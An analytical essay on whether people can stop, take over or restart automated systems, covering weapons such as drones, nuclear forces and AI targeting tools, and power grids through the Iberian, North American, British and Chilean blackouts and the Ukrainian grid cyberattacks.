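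At 28 m/s, a drone that loses its link 1 km from its target flies alone for about 36 seconds. During that time the operator can't call it back, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A person chose the target in this case, but Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone can search for and select targets itself. Without a link, such a drone could be out of human control for most of its flight.

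Long-range attacks raise the same problem. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian air bases and steered them through mobile phone networks. The service later said that some of the drones lost the signal, switched to AI guidance along a planned route and finished the attack.

Engineers have found other ways to deal with jamming. During 2025, both armies used large numbers of drones that unreel a hair-thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, so the operator keeps control until impact. Fibre adds weight, can snag or snap, and typically limits the drone to 10 or 20 km. Satellite links reach further, but the operator's ability to override the drone then depends on whoever runs the satellites. In early 2026 Russian forces were steering some drones through Starlink terminals. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, then worked with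 Ukraine to block terminals not on an approved list.

Designers also decide whether a drone returns, lands, crashes or carries on when it loses contact with its operator. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a drone that can't stay within its limits and can't reach its operator must break off the attack. People then control when it stops through the time and area they set in advance, much as engineers choose a relay's settings.

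### Nuclear weapons

Electronics in nuclear forces mostly work as locks. American weapons have permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone without the right code from arming the weapons. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their keys together. Normally a second centre must send the same command, and other centres in the squadron can send a command to inhibit the launch.

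Designers want the weapon always to work when a president orders it and never to work otherwise. Failed electronics make an unordered launch less likely, but they also make the weapon less likely to work when ordered. Armed forces therefore build several separate links to carry the order, including aircraft that can relay it to submarines by very-low-frequency radio or launch land-based missiles themselves. Britain balances the two aims differently. Its submarine crews need no outside code to fire, so cutting the link to London would not disable the missiles.

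Commanders can recall a bomber after takeoff. Under American Cold War procedure, crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an order to attack. A crew that lost contact before receiving the order would therefore go home, unlike a drone that continues its mission when jammed. The United States cannot recall or destroy its own ballistic missiles in flight.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case its leaders died before they could give an order. Former Soviet officers describe sensors that look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether the links to the leadership still work. If the system detects explosions and the links have failed, a small crew in a bunker receives the authority to launch. In these accounts a person makes the final decision, but the crew's only information comes from the system.

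### AI targeting tools

The Pentagon also uses AI before anyone touches a weapon. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, drone video and other reports on one screen and marks possible targets for people to review. The system had more than 20,000 users by 2025. As of late 2026, the Pentagon still says publicly that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

People reviewing targets may have little time for each one. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in an American army corps could match a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to accept or dismiss. Split equally among 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds per decision. If Maven failed, 20 people couldn't take over the work of 2,000, so the corps would have to attack far fewer targets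 or check them much less carefully.

+972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's Lavender system had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking information. If the officers were right, people could still stop a strike, but such brief reviews rarely gave them grounds to do so.

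The table applies the three jobs of an override to each class.

| Weapon | Stop | Take over | Restart | With the electronics dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-10 | Pilot switches to cables and rods | Yes, with heavy controls | Not needed to fly home | Flyable |
| F-16, F-35 | Pilot can cancel some functions | Not the stabilising | One channel at a time at best | Pilot ejects |
| Warship's steering and engines | Local control | Yes, with enough sailors | Often possible under way | Slow hand steering |
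| Tank | Crew switches modes | Yes, at shorter range | Possible in the field | Gun works, tank may not move |
| Towed howitzer | Crew ignores the computer | Yes, more slowly | Rarely urgent | Still useful |
| Patriot, Aegis, Phalanx | Hold fire, change mode or turn a key | The decision to fire, if there is time | Usually too late for the current attack | No defence |
| Satellite-guided shell | Only before firing | Crew uses ordinary shells | No | Flies on with little or no guidance |
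| Drone with a working link | Operator turns it away | Operator flies it | Sometimes, if the link returns | Crashes |
| Drone that attacks after losing its link | Only by limits set beforehand | No | Only if the link returns | Crashes |
| Nuclear ballistic missile | Only before launch | Crews can use other links | Before launch only | Stays in its silo or tube |
| AI targeting tool | Reviewer rejects the target | Only for far fewer targets | Usually possible | Staff return to slower methods |

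### What testers did to American weapons

GAO's 2018 audit is the most detailed public account of how crews cope when someone interferes with a weapon's computers. The auditors read test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017, most of them still under development. They interviewed officials from every military test organisation, the National Security Agency and nine programme offices. In the tests, testers posing as hackers attacked a weapon while its usual operators ran it.

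Nearly all the weapons had weaknesses that could make a mission fail. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a test official told the auditors that such times mean little because a real attacker can spend months. In one weapon, only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test had been fixed, and the testers used the same weaknesses again.

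The operators' reactions matter more for manual override. In several tests they didn't notice the intrusion, and one test team went undetected for weeks. When a team forced one system to reboot, the operators weren't suspicious because it often crashed. On another system, the intrusion alarm was always red and people had stopped looking at it. One team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system while watching their response. In that case, an operator may be trying to override the system through a screen that the attacker controls.

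Operators sometimes noticed an attack but couldn't respond effectively. In one test, they tried to block the hackers, who easily got around them. In another, they needed outside help to restore the weapon. GAO doesn't describe any test in which a crew switched the computers off and kept fighting by hand.

Some programme officials thought the tests unrealistic because the hackers received more information about the weapons than an enemy would have. Test officials answered that real attackers have far more time and money than the test teams. One team had only 41 hours with the weapon, and the teams generally did not test industrial control systems. Engineers may also have fixed some of the weaknesses before the weapons reached the troops. No figure more precise than "nearly all" is available, because GAO had to keep the weapons' names and details secret.

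### What the later audits add

Eight years on, cybersecurity testing still tends to come late. Fast-track programmes, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition, are meant to deliver within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of 19 had completed, or planned to complete, key cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Fewer traditional major programmes completed theirs on time than the year before. The programme to replace the radar on the B-52, a nuclear bomber, plans two of its main cybersecurity tests for after production has begun, when faults cost more to fix.

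The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of 12 systems survivable. It rated four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 30% of systems had been rated survivable. The improvement may be luck, because even if each system still had a 30% chance, six or more out of 12 would be rated survivable about one year in eight.

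DOT&E assessed 26 test programmes and judged 16 of them adequate. In some of the others, safety rules restricted testers, or parts of the network were off limits to simulated cyberattacks. DOT&E also tested weapons against cyberattacks more often than against electromagnetic threats such as jamming. This is a serious gap because jamming can cut off an operator's control of a drone. In its chapter on test resources, DOT&E calls for more range space for electromagnetic warfare and unmanned systems.

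DOT&E put further findings on missile defence in a classified report, and published nothing on the effectiveness of several other weapons because it lacked data. Commanders may get little use from the assessments they receive. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a Pentagon official, McKeown, who doubted whether the commands that fight wars understood what the cyber assessments meant for their missions.

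Secrecy is one obstacle, and the scope of the audits is another. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, grades weapons on effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, but not on whether the crew could do the job with the automation off. The closest requirement, from 2015, is that weapons be designed to keep their critical functions in a degraded cyber environment, and a second computer can satisfy it without any manual control. A tank's hand crank or a ship's hand pump may work well, but outsiders can't tell from these audits whether anyone tried it.

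### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law didn't require and cut its staff. According to GAO's review of the results, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office went from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Of the original positions, 106 were filled at the time, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

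By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 positions. According to GAO figures, the cyber assessment programme was cut from ten positions to five and then returned to nine, while the land weapons group was cut from 19 to four and had only five in January.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Programmes per authorised position still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Military Times (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, and that staff pointed to gaps in their electronic warfare expertise.

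A submarine crew can steer the Navy's Mk 48 torpedo through a wire until the wire breaks, after which the torpedo searches for the target on its own. The Navy fired 30 of them in two exercises in May 2025. In July the test office, DOT&E, dropped the torpedo from its list for operational testing because it no longer counted as a major programme, so the office didn't evaluate either exercise. The mine-hunting version of the Littoral Combat Ship is still on the list, but DOT&E reports that the Navy doesn't intend to carry out the ship's outstanding cyber evaluation.

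Hegseth defends the changes by arguing that slow procurement is itself dangerous. In a speech quoted by Military Times, he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He is right that procurement is slow, since major programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) argues that testing mostly reveals delays that unrealistic plans have already caused, and it recommends involving testers earlier. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had put it on more equal terms with the officers who run weapon programmes (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

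The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The auditors did not identify a case where this had already happened. Congress had asked the test office to report how the cuts affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

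## Blackouts and failures without an attacker

Large blackouts leave much better public evidence than failed weapons do. Relays and power stations record events to a fraction of a second, control rooms record their phone calls, and regulators can order companies to hand over data. Investigators can often work out what operators tried to do by hand and how many minutes or seconds they had.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

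At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its 472-page final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation to journalists, sets out the sequence of events, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the full report.

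The trouble was high voltage. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid. A surplus of it in one area raises the voltage there. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, and for each phase of the line the surplus is roughly

Q = ω · (C · V² − L · I²)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, C and L are the line's capacitance and inductance, V is the voltage to ground and I is the current. When less current flows, the second term shrinks, so the surplus grows and the voltage rises. The higher voltage then increases the first term.

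Operators can bring the voltage down by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain no automatic controller switched the reactors, so an operator had to decide on each one and order the switching.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, counts more than 100 manual switching actions by grid operators that affected the voltage on the morning of the blackout, mostly on reactors and lines. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review and have an interest in who is blamed. But EPRI adapted its list of actions from ENTSO-E's earlier factual report, so I would trust the counts more than the criticism.

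In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, and the swings died down. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The swings had also caused periods of low voltage, during which operators disconnected reactors. According to EPRI, they disconnected 17 in one ten-minute period that morning.

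By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe, but it then started to rise. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at the time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
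| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Spanish rules made the voltage rise worse because they had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it produces. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, which at that ratio would remove about 100 Mvar of absorption, roughly what one large shunt reactor absorbs. Each plant that tripped afterwards reduced absorption further.

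The voltage limits also left almost no margin for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted.

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large trip. If an operator had needed 20 seconds to notice and understand the rise, and then 15 seconds to select, check and confirm each reactor, that operator could have connected two before the transformer near Granada tripped. The panel found that the operators could not have connected the remaining reactors in time because manual switching takes too long.

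The override failed because the operators ran out of time. They had equipment that would have lowered the voltage, and they had used it all morning. EPRI points out that the software that checks whether the grid is secure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes. After a burst of switching, operators may be looking at results that no longer match the state of the grid.

Manual switching was only one of several causes. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they don't show that the unused 42% of reactor capacity would have been enough. Several large conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica (2026), which runs the Spanish transmission grid and switches the reactors, says it did not fail. Its press release lists the root causes as the two oscillations, incorrect disconnections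 of generators, and generators that controlled voltage less well than the rules require. The panel's diagram of causes includes all of these as well as the manually switched reactors.

### Why automatic load shedding did not help

Both countries had relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. The relays worked as designed, but they were designed for a grid that has lost generation and is otherwise working normally. In Spain the frequency fell only after the overvoltage had tripped the generators, and two seconds later the lines to France were disconnected.

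Load shedding was also the wrong response to high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, which increases the reactive surplus, as in the formula above. EPRI warns that load-shedding schemes sometimes make an overvoltage worse. They can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same local circuits, so the grid loses some generation along with the demand.

More spinning machines would not have kept Spain in step with its neighbours either, according to the panel's simulations.

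### Restarting the Iberian grid

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Restoration was much slower than the collapse and depended far more on people. Spanish operators imported power from France and Morocco while trying to build live islands around black-start power stations.

Several of these islands failed. In Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, operators had to abandon restarts from local plants and bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Solar and wind plants that nobody could control remotely disturbed the balance of small islands, where a few megawatts can have a large effect.

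Telephones were a problem too. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and power stations failed.

Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00, about 15 and a half hours after the collapse. The manual means of restarting were therefore adequate but slow, and they depended heavily on neighbours whose grids were still live. An isolated country could not have replaced its failed islands this way. The case also provides little evidence about restarting without SCADA, since the transmission operators still had their control rooms.

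### What the panel wants to automate

The panel wants wind and solar plants to respond to voltage directly instead of following their own output. It also wants defence plans that react to fast voltage changes, and load shedding that leaves a local circuit connected if it is sending power into the grid.

Accounts of the recommendation on reactors differ. According to Power Magazine, the recommendation is that grid operators control them automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation, for a detailed analysis of the options and a common European approach "where appropriate". All the recommendations are voluntary.

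The argument for automatic reactors is strong because a controller can connect one as soon as the voltage passes a set level. EPRI notes that such schemes work well elsewhere but are not widespread in Spain. Overvoltage also causes problems outside Spain. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that a later ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

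But someone would have to choose the settings in advance, as with relays, and poor settings could make reactors switch in and out repeatedly. The panel found many bad settings in the generators' protection, which was already automatic. It therefore also asks grid operators to check those settings and to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days.

### North America, 14 August 2003

Before the North American blackout of 2003, operators in Ohio had more than an hour to act and working remote controls, but didn't know they needed to use them. About 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

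The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. Shortly after 14:14 that day, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled. Nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped working, so the lack of alarms seemed to mean that the grid was running normally.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. A second identical computer can't prevent this kind of common-mode failure. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds.

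The computers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and nobody in IT had told the control room that anything was wrong.

FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements, and its operators could still open and close breakers. If they had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens one by one, though this would have been slow and tedious. From 15:05, high-voltage lines began to sag into overgrown trees and trip. Neighbouring utilities, field staff and a nuclear plant rang the control room about odd readings. The operators compared these calls with their own out-of-date information and discounted them.

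By about 15:46 FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to understand the danger. The only action that might still have prevented the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak that year. Nobody tried, and the task force thinks it may already have been too late. At 16:06 another major line failed, and from then on relays disconnected lines and generators faster than anyone could follow.

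The override failed the first test because the person in charge could not tell that something was wrong. If the alarms had worked, the operators would have had 41 minutes to act between the first of FirstEnergy's major line failures and 15:46. That is probably enough time to decide on a deliberate local blackout, though the decision is hard and the task force found the operators poorly trained for emergencies.

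A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to watch the same grid and might have warned them. Its state estimator, the software that calculates conditions across the grid, had stopped giving usable results at 12:15. To find out why, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. The analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. A second data problem then kept the software from working properly until 16:04. Forgetting to restart an automated function is an ordinary risk of letting people override it.

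NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations. This is fair, since FirstEnergy could have installed an alarm to signal when the alarm system failed, and its IT staff could have phoned the operators.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on a Friday, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and that should have been the end of it. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, describes what happened instead:

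- About 150 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection reacted to the disturbance.
- The control system of Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm, became unstable and cut the farm's output by 737 MW.
- A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down because its speed sensors disagreed, removing another 244 MW.
- The frequency then fell fast enough to trip a further 350 to 430 MW of small generators.

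The total loss was now about 1,500 MW, but the system operator had reserves to cover only 1,000 MW. The frequency stopped falling after 25 seconds and began to recover. About a minute after the lightning strike, one of Little Barford's gas turbines shut down too, and the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz. Relays then disconnected 1.15 million customers.

Unlike in Spain, load shedding was the right response, and it worked. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds. But although the relays cut 892 MW of demand from local networks, demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW, which suggests that about 550 MW of small generators stopped supplying power at the same time.

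Control-room staff called up more reserves, which helped return the frequency to 50 Hz within five minutes, and local network companies reconnected everyone within 45 minutes. Two of those companies started before the system operator had told them to. They had the skill and equipment to restore supply but not the authority, which matters when a grid is still short of power. Ofgem found that starting early could have endangered the recovery, and the two companies agreed to pay £1.5 million.

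Staff at Little Barford also used an override successfully. About a minute and a half after the lightning strike, they shut down the second gas turbine by hand because of safety concerns. This was probably sensible for the power station, but it removed another 187 MW from a grid that was badly short of power.

### Trains that drivers could not restart

The worst disruption was on the railways, although most trains never lost their electricity supply. The frequency was below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds, and within the first fifth of a second, software disconnected the motors on 29 trains of two related Siemens models. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains why many of them stayed where they were.

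The trains had two versions of the software. Drivers of trains with the older version could clear the lock-out by resetting the batteries, which got seven trains moving again. Trains with the newer version stayed locked until a technician connected a laptop, and 22 trains had to wait for a technician to arrive. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including some stuck behind the locked ones. The rail operators cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

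Siemens had removed the driver's reset on purpose. A driver often can't tell which fault has stopped the train, and a reset after a serious one, such as damaged electrical equipment, could restore the current and start a fire. Requiring a technician is reasonable for such faults. It was a mistake to require one for low supply frequency too, because low frequency is unrelated to the train's condition and the danger ends when the frequency recovers.

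A drop in grid frequency affects every train on the network at once, and all those with the same software react in the same way, whereas most faults that lock a train affect only that train. The operator first sent 18 technicians, which was too few because the trains were scattered along several lines and some were hard to reach.

The case fails the test of skill, numbers and authority. Drivers were present, but the software did not allow them to restart the trains, and the people authorised to do so were too few and too far away. Siemens agreed to change the software so that the trains recover by themselves. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* reports that the train operator counted 60 units that shut down, about twice the regulator's figure for trains, so the exact scale is uncertain.

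### Chile, 25 February 2025

At 15:15 a failure on a 500 kV line shut down Chile's national grid and left 98.9% of the country without electricity, according to DNV's *Power Markets Weekly*. The failure began in the control and communications equipment of the line's protective relays, which compare the current at the two ends of the line and trip if the readings don't match.

The blackout also cut power to the site of the main control centre of Transelec, the country's largest transmission company, and its SCADA then failed. Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile* reports that, according to the national system operator, this made a fast reconnection impossible. The operator's head confirmed at a press conference that failures of remote control and computer systems had delayed the restoration, the article adds.

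Operators can restart a grid from the control room only if the control system works without grid power. Transelec's control building should have had this independence, but an audit by the consulting firm Quanta Technology found that the required tests would have revealed potential weaknesses in the building's power supply, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*. The blackout weakened the control system that operators needed to restore power, so their override was not independent of the grid.

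It is hard to tell how many hours this added to the recovery. The system operator said that 90% of consumption was back by midnight, less than nine hours after the collapse, according to Primicias' *Chile vuelve a la normalidad tras el apagón masivo que causó pánico*. Restoring the whole grid took more than ten hours. Spain took longer with its main control systems working, but its grid and the kind of collapse were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCADA.

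The blame is also in dispute. The system operator commissioned the audit of Transelec, and the Chilean regulator has brought charges against the system operator and eight electricity companies. But according to several accounts, the control-system failure slowed the restart, and it did not prevent it. This fits what the American utilities told FERC about restoration without SCADA. Chile's experience is better evidence than their plans because power was actually restored, though it doesn't show how long people could have managed if the computers had stayed down for days.

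### Why successful saves rarely get a report

An engineer who read only blackout investigations would conclude that manual control almost always fails. Investigators mostly study the days on which it did.

According to the 2003 investigation, a large transformer belonging to AEP, one of FirstEnergy's neighbours, was severely overloaded on eleven days in the summer of 2002. Each time, AEP's staff made the grid secure again by switching equipment, rearranging generation and taking every other step short of cutting off customers. The overloads used up an estimated 30% of the transformer's remaining life, but there was no blackout. The public would probably have heard little about these eleven days without the much bigger failure nearby a year later.

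Europe's rules build in this bias. They require an expert panel to investigate an incident only if it reaches the top two levels of a severity scale. That threshold can be high. According to the extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations counted either. If the operators had connected enough reactors at 12:32, there would probably have been no panel, and few people outside the industry would know how close Spain had come to a blackout.

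Some grid failures are serious enough to get a full investigation even when the power stays on, as it did in continental Europe in January 2021. A series of equipment trips split the continental grid in two, and grid operators responded with both automatic and manual measures, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*.

Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous situations a year that need manual action and handle 995 successfully. If two of the five failures grow into large blackouts, that year's investigations will cover two failures and no successes, although operators succeeded 99.5% of the time. Their real success rate is unknown and could be much lower, because nobody publishes the number of such situations. NERC does publish how often relays operate, including the thousands of times they work correctly, so comparisons based on public records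 will tend to make people look worse than relays.

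## Cyberattacks and recovery by hand

After a cyberattack, unlike after an accidental failure, an intruder may also be giving commands to the grid and may have damaged the equipment that operators need for the recovery. Few publicly confirmed attacks have cut off electricity, and the two best-documented ones both happened in Ukraine.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at dozens of substations belonging to three regional electricity companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators who watched the cursors move across their screens as the breakers opened, but could not log in to stop the attack.

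The companies took SCADA offline, so control room staff could no longer monitor or switch the substations. The companies then sent engineers to operate the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The crews changed the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers again, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* by the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation.

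One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations starting at about 15:35, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). All its 80,000 affected customers had power again by 18:56. Crews restored an average of one substation every seven minutes, so several must have been working at once. Published times for the whole recovery range from under four hours to six, probably because the three companies finished at different times.

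The intruders had attacked local distribution, and the transmission grid that feeds it was still live, so the crews only had to reconnect customers and did not need a black start. The weather was unusually mild, above 10 °C in much of the country, which made the outage less dangerous and probably helped the crews on the road.

The telephones were a weak point, as the American utilities had told FERC they might be. A control room without SCADA can still use customers' calls to work out which streets have no power, but a flood of fake calls blocked at least one company's call centre. Idaho National Laboratory adds that interference with the phone system seriously hampered communication among responders.

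Restoring the control system took far longer than restoring power. The intruders had wrecked some of the equipment that carried commands to the substations, and the companies no longer trusted their networks. Idaho National Laboratory found that the companies were still operating substations by hand more than two months later. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer writing in Control Global (2016), reported the same after four months. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, put the loss of automation at almost a year in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*. They disagree with the common view that the six-hour recovery was a defensive success.

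The Australian Signals Directorate's target of three months in isolation would have covered only part of that year. None of these accounts includes the number of staff involved. To keep two people at each of 50 substations around the clock, the companies would have needed about 280 staff, using the same calculation as for the American utility with 40 bases and patrols.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews. CISA's team spoke to staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently examine the technical evidence, although members of the SANS team saw some of it. Interviews are a reasonable source for what people did by hand, since closing a breaker with a handle leaves little trace in a computer log.

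### Kyiv, December 2016

On 17 December 2016, another attack cut off 200 MW of demand at a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study* (2020) puts the outage at 1.25 hours and attributes the quick recovery to manual switching. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) puts it at 72 minutes, from 23:53 to 01:05. Engineers switched to manual mode and began restoring power after about half an hour, according to The Hacker News (2016).

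The attack cut off more demand than the one in 2015, but the recovery was faster. A crew can reconnect a large substation about as quickly as a small one, so the time needed to restore power by hand depends mainly on how many sites crews have to visit.

The 2016 attack was also much faster. In 2015 the intruders operated the breakers by hand, which took 20 people 45 minutes, according to Lee and Conway. The software used in 2016 could do such work in 45 seconds. An operator who notices a 45-minute attack early can still save some of the substations, but in 45 seconds might only see the first alarms and start to work out what they mean. Faster attacks are much harder to stop, but they don't increase the time crews need to drive to the substations.

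The restart could have been the most dangerous part of the attack. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably also meant to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be exposed to damage when power came back. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that this part of the attack failed, and that other protection might have prevented the damage anyway. If it had worked, the outage could have lasted months.

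This complicates the case for restoring power as fast as possible. In what would have been a one-hour outage, a crew that closes a breaker without checking the relay could damage a transformer so badly that it has to be replaced. If checking the protection takes 20 minutes and each crew has three substations to restore, the checks add an hour to the outage. Weiss says replacing major equipment can take 9 to 18 months, so the extra hour is probably justified if there is any sign that someone has tampered with the relays.

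### Did old equipment save Ukraine?

People often attribute Ukraine's recovery in 2015 to its old equipment. E&E News credited "Soviet-era manual controls" in July 2016, and the American "retro" law was based on the same idea.

The explanation is partly wrong because the three companies had enough automation for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. SANS and E-ISAC think this made them attractive targets. Without remote control, the intruders would have had to visit each substation.

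Older equipment may have helped with the recovery because crews could close the breakers on site, though they can do the same with many modern breakers. Trained people may be harder to find. Lee and Conway mostly credit grid operators who still knew how to run the grid manually and had practice with ordinary equipment failures. According to Sobczak and Behr, many Ukrainians had lived with electricity rationing for most of a decade after independence, and the rural areas attacked were used to power cuts. Workers on a very reliable grid get less practice dealing with failures.

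The case doesn't show how much hand-operated equipment and practised crews each contributed to the recovery, since all three companies had both. It also doesn't show that a modern grid would have failed. SANS and E-ISAC found nothing specific to Ukraine in the attack method, but they expected the effects to differ between countries.

Distance and staffing can be put into numbers. If c crews share n substations, and each substation takes t hours including the drive, the recovery takes roughly (n / c) · t hours. For 50 substations:

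| Crews | 1 hour per substation | 3 hours per substation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 h | 6 h |
| 10 | 5 h | 15 h |
| 5 | 10 h | 30 h |

The Ukrainian recovery, at three hours per substation, fits the quicker half of the table. The fictional utility in Idaho National Laboratory's case study needs at least that long just to reach a site, and has cut its staff so far that it can cover only a few substations at a time. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier with a workforce in one small region than for a utility spread across several states.

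Long recoveries can also outlast the substation batteries, since half of the times in the table exceed the eight hours of battery power that FERC's utilities counted on. A crew that arrives after the battery is flat may still be able to close the breaker mechanically, but it needs a portable generator to power the relays before it can safely restore supply.

There is some evidence that a modern utility can run by hand. Weiss describes an American one that lost SCADA in a cyberattack and operated manually for about four months, with staff in its substations. But he doesn't name it, so outsiders can't check how large it was or what it gave up. He also quotes Ray Parks, a former Sandia National Laboratories security assessor, who said staff at every power station and refinery he visited claimed to have a manual backup plan. When Parks asked who would stand where and when they had last tested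 it, the plans turned out to be a sham.

A utility can improve on this without staffing every substation. In a paper described by E&E News, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman proposed putting more people and non-programmable controls at the most vital parts of the grid. One of them remembered a worker called Fred, who slept at the substation with his dog and would change a setting when asked. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was a step backward. Thomas has a point if the money for these measures comes out of the security budget, but in 2015 the digital defences had already failed by the time crews drove out to the substations.

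### Poland, December 2025

When intruders attacked wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, at least 30 farms lost remote monitoring and control but kept generating, because losing a control link doesn't open a breaker. There was therefore little need to send crews out by truck that day. A SANS Institute author had seen many utilities lose SCADA without any effect on the power supply, and NERC's statistics on control-room outages show the same for North America.

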